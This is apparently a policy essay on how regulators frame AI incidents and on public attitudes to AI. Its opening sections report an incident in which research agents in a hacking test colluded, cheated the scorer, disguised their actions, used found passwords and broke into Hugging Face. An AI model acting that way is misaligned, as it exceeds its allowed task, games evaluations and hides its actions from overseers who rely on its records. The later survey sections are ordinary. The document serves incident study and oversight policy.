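Under the misuse framing, an investigator would look for the person behind the attack, though there may not be one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The investigator would check this against the instructions that staff gave the agents, and would ask who had exposed the Hugging Face passwords that the agents found on the internet and used. A security agency would also treat the incident as information about what criminals could soon do. OpenAI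 expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately.

Police would have a less obvious role. In an October 2026 opinion piece, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan suggests that criminal hacking laws may not cover the acts of autonomous agents the way consumer protection law does. A crime would be hard to prove if prosecutors had to show that a particular person intended the break-in.

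### Evidence of misalignment

OpenAI calls the agents' behavior misaligned and identifies four patterns that contributed to it. The agents cheated to get a better result, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

The evidence for the second pattern is quite strong. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is a good reason for OpenAI to provide agents with an acceptable way to give up, though it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack.

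A separate investigation by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They took part because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

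The two accounts differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had already obtained the answers by cheating and saw a risk that the scorer would detect this. The accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes agents that continued the attack for this reason. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

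Under this framing, the remedy depends on the agents' motives. Hiding the answers better might be enough if the agents were only trying to get the answers, but if training taught them to manipulate whatever judges them, the same problem could appear in a test with no answers to steal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate how training produced the motives behind the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers.

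The records can also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents had disguised some of their actions. The examples they saw were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out more sophisticated ones. A court in a chatbot case can usually assume that the chatbot did not alter its own conversation log, but an investigator of misalignment has to check whether the AI altered its records.

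The investigation had other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. OpenAI did not pay them, but it set the dates the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives these as 7 to 13 July. In the full report, METR (2026) gives the formal start as 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore excluded the first signs in May and OpenAI's own decisions. That is reasonable for a study of how the agents behaved, but it leaves out most questions about the company's conduct.

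### The company's conduct

An investigator of product harm would first ask why the test continued after 27 June, who approved restarting it on 7 July and what they knew, and whether the company had told customers or investors that its tests were secure. The best evidence would be internal messages, safety procedures and marketing material.

The framing fits the case imperfectly. The research model was not a product, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its services. A regulator that relied on complaints from those customers would have had no warning. Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, like someone hit by a car during a manufacturer's road test, but it could still argue that OpenAI had supervised its own test badly.

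Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prefers this framing of such incidents. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports his view that people should stop describing agents as if they had their own desires. He said in September 2026 that reviews of the records showed AI systems carrying out instructions, and suggested that the developers who gave those instructions should be liable.

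This only partly conflicts with OpenAI's account. OpenAI told the agents to solve difficult hacking tasks, but it did not tell them to attack another company, and their reasoning shows that many understood this. Ferguson's description of the cause therefore seems too simple, but his conclusion about liability could still be right, because a company can be responsible for a dangerous test whether or not the system followed its instructions.

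Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Ferguson argued the agency was stretching its authority by penalising a developer for what others might do with a general tool. The two positions are more consistent than they look, because somebody else would have misused Rytr's tool, while the agents in the Hugging Face case were working for their own developer.

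### What is known about the FTC's investigation

Accounts of how the FTC's investigation started differ. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), citing Reuters, connects it to a series of incidents reported since July. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency launched it in the summer, and Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say only that it began earlier in the year. Axios reported that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. If so, that disclosure cannot have started the investigation, though it may have changed the investigation's direction.

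An official described the FTC inquiry as industry-wide and said it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information of more than 50 pages each. Infobae reported that they cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November, it had announced no legal action against either company, and an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

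The FTC may have requested marketing materials to compare the companies' safety claims with their records, since it regularly investigates misleading claims. METR's inclusion is harder to explain this way, because its known role was to help the companies study incidents, but it may hold useful evidence. None of this shows that the FTC has decided that the break-in was a consumer protection matter.

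American law may also have gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act without permission. A task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, so the government would at least know what happened.

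### The European response

The European Commission's AI Office has treated the incidents as a matter of controlling powerful models. It first asked companies about their safeguards, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of models after release. On 6 November it sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says the Commission wants to know how many incidents there have been, which models caused them and which took place in Europe. The companies had sent reports, but she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

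Counting incidents will require its own convention. The break-in could count as one incident because the agents attacked one company, as several if each compromised system counts separately, or as about 700 if each participating agent does. Two companies that use different rules could report very different totals for similar events.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers the case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On this view, a model's actions can bring it under the Act, which would cover the harm to Hugging Face, but the Commission would have no authority over the test until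 something had gone wrong.

The training threshold would also have been of limited use here. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that put extremely high effort into reasoning about their tasks. A model does this reasoning while it is running, so a measure of the computation used in training doesn't capture that effort.

### Whether the same safeguards would work for all three

A sceptic could say that the framing doesn't matter much. A safeguard can stop an agent from stealing a password whatever the agent's reason, so isolated networks, limited access, good monitoring and prompt incident reports would help against a criminal, a misaligned system and a careless company. OpenAI's plan after the incident supports this view, as it covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response together. OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the recorded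 attacks and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions.

This is a good argument for starting with the safeguards that everyone wants, but the reviewer was not running during ExploitGym. OpenAI had left out several protections to find out what the models could do without them. This practice is sensible for studying misuse, since an attacker may get around the protections, but it is dangerous if the model itself might misbehave, because the test removes the safeguards just when the model has a reason to attack something.

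The choice of test also affects the result. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. If 5% of runs went wrong without these and 0.05% with them, a consumer regulator might care most about the second figure, but someone worried about misalignment would also want to know the first. Even at the lower rate, a million runs would include 500 failures.

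The repairs in early July are probably the best evidence that framing made a practical difference. Responders treated the compromised store mainly as a security problem. They closed the routes they had found and removed the agents' access, as one would after an attack by an outsider. But the research model had been training while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. Closing the old routes did not remove this tendency, and agents found new routes within a day of the restart. If the responders had suspected misalignment, they would have had a reason to stop using the model until somebody had studied it, as OpenAI did on 25 July.

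Better security alone might also have prevented the attack, for example if the new store had been unable to reach the internet. Stopping the test on 27 June for any reason would also have prevented it. The company could have had a simple, inexpensive rule to suspend any test in which isolated agents began to communicate, but a team that expected only human attackers would have had no particular reason to write one.

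## What studies of public concern about AI have found

In their work, developers, safety researchers, lawyers and regulators mostly argue about misuse, misalignment and product harm. Members of the public have somewhat different worries, and often rank job loss near the top. None of the three framings covers job loss well, because an AI system can replace a translator even if it has no defect, no hidden aims and no malicious user.

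### What worries Americans

In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans about possible consequences of the growth of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives these results:

| Possible consequence | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65% |
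| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

The hacking item could cover misuse, misalignment or both, because it doesn't specify whether a person directs the AI. The poll took place three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a single poll can't show whether the break-in raised the figure. Job losses, dependence and inequality could all result from AI that works well and people choose to use.

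The figure for extinction is hard to interpret because "high risk" may mean either that an event is likely or that it is likely enough to worry about, given how bad it would be. Someone might call a 5% chance of extinction high and a 5% chance of mass unemployment low.

Pew, an American research organisation, has asked about concern in the same way since 2021. Its respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the share who are more concerned than excited, most recently among 3,488 adults in June 2026:

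| Year | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Overall concern jumped in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. But in the same three years it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, which a regulator who followed only the total would have missed. Expectations about work have also worsened, with 71% of adults in 2026 thinking AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

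Younger Americans use AI more than older Americans, but they also worry about it more. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. Among those under 50, 57% used ChatGPT, twice the share of older people. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. The Treasury's familiarity factor would suggest that people who use AI more worry about it less. One possible reason for the difference is that people can know a chatbot well and still not know how it will affect their careers, and the young have most of their careers ahead of them.

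### How much depends on the question

Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five American surveys. In each, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the percentages depended on which answers were offered. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited", 37% chose it and 9% were mainly excited.

Comparing two of the 2026 polls also shows the effect of a middle answer. Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years and allowed the answers "equally positive and negative" and "not sure". In the ABC poll, nearly everyone chose either good or bad for society.

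| | Negative or bad | Positive or good | Equal or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| ABC, October 2026 | 57% | 42% | Not reported |

If both polls measured the same opinion, then of the 44% who were undecided in Pew's poll, about 17 points went to "bad" and 26 to "good" in the other poll. The undecided would then lean towards a favourable view of AI, and Pew's 24-point negative lead would exaggerate the public's hostility. The comparison is rough because eight months separated the polls and only Pew asked about the next 20 years.

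Negative views also no longer outnumber positive ones when people consider AI's effect on themselves. In the ABC poll, respondents were almost evenly split, with 50% saying AI was good for them personally and 49% saying it was bad.

Opinions about the pace of AI development seem less sensitive to wording. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% chose "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Almost everyone in the October poll chose one of these three answers, yet the share choosing "too fast" was close to Pew's.

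About 8 in 10 people in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also rated economic growth as highly important. Respondents could call every goal very important, so the answers don't show how much growth they would give up for more control.

### Experts and the public

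In 2024 Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts who had written for or presented at 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pew found the experts. Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* covers respondents' specific worries.

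| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62% | 53% |
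| Little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts and the public differ greatly about jobs and human contact, but they hold similar views on bias, misinformation and trust. The last three largely concern whether AI and the institutions around it work properly, and experts may see the failures first-hand. The public is not more pessimistic about every job, since 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

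The expert figures describe only the people who replied, and they depend on who attends AI conferences. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure of 56% implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's.

Experts' views also differed by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Academics may know less about what companies do, or company staff may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. The survey can't separate these explanations.

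Renn would let experts estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate, but not decide how much those jobs matter. Researchers at a machine learning conference are probably not specialists in employment. Even if an AI researcher who expects to benefit personally estimates the number correctly, they may give too little weight to a cashier losing their job.

In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked American experts and registered voters about the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks, from bias to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than experts did, and wanted slower development. Both groups preferred international oversight to control by a national government or by companies. Pew has since asked both groups about personal benefit and human connection, and the 2026 polls have updated the public's figures. The expert figures are now two years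 old and predate the Hugging Face attack.

### Surveys outside the United States

In early 2025 Pew Research Center asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil. *How People Around the World View AI* reports that a median of 34% of adults were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with only 16% in South Korea, so the divide isn't simply between rich and poor countries.

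A median across countries gives each country equal weight, so Greece, with about 10 million people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. It reflects opinion in a typical country, which can differ a lot from the opinion of a typical person.

Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of Americans, Germans and Japanese. Opinions in countries such as India and Kenya may change more as people learn about AI. In the 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, Americans divided along cultural lines only after reading about it.

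The results of more recent surveys seem to conflict. Gallup asked about AI in 37 countries in 2026. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of them. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. In the same month, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality in a 37-country survey by Pew.

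These results can all be true. A Kenyan student might feel positive about AI because it helps her study and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide and often occurred in the same people, which supports this reading. If a survey makes such people choose one feeling, their answers will depend heavily on how the question is worded.

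Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries that examined the reasons for concern in more depth. The researchers varied AI's effects on employment and profits, then asked respondents how strictly governments should regulate AI at work. Support for strict rules was highest when workers lost jobs and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Respondents seem to have considered whether anybody gained enough to justify the losses. If they had mainly resented companies that profit from layoffs, support should have been highest when profits rose. The survey dates from spring 2024, so it can't show whether the incidents of 2026 changed these views.

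### Whom people trust to control AI

Pew Research Center's 25-country survey also covered trust in different regulators, with medians reported in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* and *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025).

| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
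| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI varied widely; it was 89% in India and 22% in Greece. People who liked the EU, the United States or China in general were more likely to trust it to regulate AI, so some of these answers probably have little to do with AI.

US survey results support this suspicion. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under a Republican president, Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become the less confident party, with 74% reporting little or no confidence, compared with 61% of Republicans. To learn what people think of a particular agency, a concern assessor would have to ask about that agency by name.

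Distrust of companies stayed at 59% overall, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Since most Americans distrust both the companies that create the risk and the government that should manage it, AI would probably score 4 or 5 for trust on the Treasury's scale. Better information from either may therefore do little to reassure people, who have reasons to doubt the source.

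### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes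 were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in the two studies that used it. Compared with the control group, they had these effects on ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation:

| Measure and scale | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
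|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, testing 69 hypotheses at the usual 5% standard would produce three or four false positives.

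Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas distraction would produce decreases. The one decrease, 0.42 in study 2, narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. Study 3 had more participants and didn't reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small reduction is still possible. The paper's title overstates these results, though they are evidence against a large effect on readers.

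The experiment also tests only part of what the critics fear. Readers can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a newspaper's front page and a parliament's timetable have limited space, so existential risk might still crowd out other subjects there. Testing that would require examining what editors and politicians did.

In study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but gave the two about the same impact. It is odd to rate bias or misinformation as roughly equal in impact to a threat to humanity. The ten-point scale may explain part of this, because someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 can rate anything worse only one point higher.

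### Messages meant to mobilise people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about harms close to daily life to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which commissions research on how to raise public concern about AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The preprint is best read as research for a campaign, though they are open about this purpose and it doesn't make their data wrong.

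Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Each message therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person (15 × 4 / 18), or roughly 3,500 times in all.

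A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times in 3,500 appearances would score +0.2. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

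These scores are relative. Each question gives one message a best vote and another a worst vote, so the votes always cancel out. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages would make people sign a petition or none would. The study had no control group and didn't measure concern before and after, so it can show which messages people prefer but not whether any of them raises concern.

Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. One message about a chatbot therapist pulled the mental health average well below zero, and without it the theme would have been neutral. Existential risk might also score better with different wording, although it ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups.

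The foundation's larger survey, conducted in June 2025, covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Of those surveyed, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But they ranked AI low on a list of important problems, below war, climate change and unemployment. The survey predates the events of 2026, so these views may have changed.

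Focus groups raised a further doubt about the jobs theme. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Even though the jobs message was the most compelling of the 18, it may lead people to retrain rather than contact a politician.

### Letting the public write the list

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an exercise that let people add their own concerns about AI. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) describes how 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for everyone. They chose the ending they preferred from two at a time. The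 organisers supplied 92 of the 136 endings, and participants wrote the other 44.

All five of the most popular endings came from participants. The top ending was about making sure people understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand. It scored 67, which roughly means it won two-thirds of its comparisons. People generally ranked oversight and good governance above any specific risk, and ranked misuse first among the specific risks.

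The participants' concern about overreliance was perceptive, since most of the documents the AI Risk Repository collected a year later left it out. They worried more about losing the ability to think critically than about the emotional dependence in the chatbot lawsuits, so they didn't exactly predict those cases. Their choice of overreliance as a concern is still a good argument for asking the public early.

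The organisers also controlled the framing by removing statements they could not act on, such as the view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. This made sense for a project meant to help developers design tests, but a concern assessor would have to record that objection, because people who hold it may be the most likely to protest. Wording may also partly explain the preference for good governance, since few people would vote against oversight in the abstract.

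Only six participants then met OpenAI at a round table. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended, among other things, that companies test for overreliance. OpenAI later decided to test for emotional reliance, but the lawsuits are a more likely reason than the recommendation, which was two years old by then.

Later in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on those principles. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge how its models should behave, and it changed some of its published rules as a result. The public had some influence over a model's behaviour in both cases, but neither company asked participants to decide whether it should build the next model.

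### Who has mobilised

The clearest opposition so far is to data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed new ones in the United States, and a larger share opposed building them nearby. By October 2026, data centres had become a prominent issue in major election campaigns.

Some people have acted on these opinions. In a 2025 report, Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states and $64 billion of data center projects that developers or officials had blocked or delayed amid local opposition. Opposition may not have caused every delay, since problems with power connections and financing can also hold up projects.

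These groups mainly represent people who live near the sites. They often object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, which they would also dislike if the building weren't used for AI. Some may fear AI as well, but an assessor can't infer that from a petition about water. Renn and Klinke's advice is useful here, because they suggest first asking whether a dispute is about risk at all, and if so, which risk.

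People inside AI companies have mobilised over a different concern. Employees signed a joint letter in July 2026, and on 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Social Europe, he warned that AI systems could escape meaningful human control. Such people know the technology well and may risk their careers by speaking out, which is a reason to investigate their claims. But the letter and the resignation do not show how many of their colleagues agree, let alone how many members of the public.

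Worry about jobs has produced less visible action relative to how widespread it is. The main exception is organised workers, such as the Hollywood screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Young people looking for a first job have no such union, and often no particular employer or building to protest against. An assessor who judged concern by the amount of protest would therefore hear a lot about water and electricity but much less from young jobseekers.

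### Compared with a full concern assessment

Taken together, the studies cover much of what a concern assessment requires, but unevenly:

| Subject | Available evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Support for human control, jobs and growth | What people would give up for each |
| Equity | Expectations of inequality, and greater worry among women and people on low incomes | What people would accept as a fair distribution |
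| Trust | Surveys in 25 countries | Trust in particular agencies and companies |
| Mobilisation potential | Polls, a ranking of messages, counts of local groups | How many worried people act, and why |
| Secondary effects | Estimates of blocked and delayed data centres | Legal costs and loss of trust in other institutions |

Different researchers collected this evidence at different times and for different purposes, so it cannot simply be combined. The people who worry about inequality in one poll may not be the people who oppose data centres in another.

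Morgan and colleagues list two related documents that IRGC produced before it closed, a 2018 workshop report on decision-making algorithms and a 2019 policy brief on deepfakes, or realistic faked recordings. Such documents usually present the views of invited experts, so they are weak evidence that IRGC studied public concern about either technology. There is no well-known example of a full IRGC-style concern assessment of AI, though a government or company may have carried one out under another name or kept the results private.

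"AI" may also be too broad a subject for one assessment. The researchers in the incinerator example asked about a particular plant, and would have learned much less by asking the town about "industry". A regulator responsible for companion chatbots would need to hear from the people who use them and from their families. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 4% of adults, or about 205 of the 5,119 respondents, used chatbots for companionship. Even with a simple random sample, figures for a group that small would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The survey also did not include children. The regulator would have to find and interview companion chatbot users separately.
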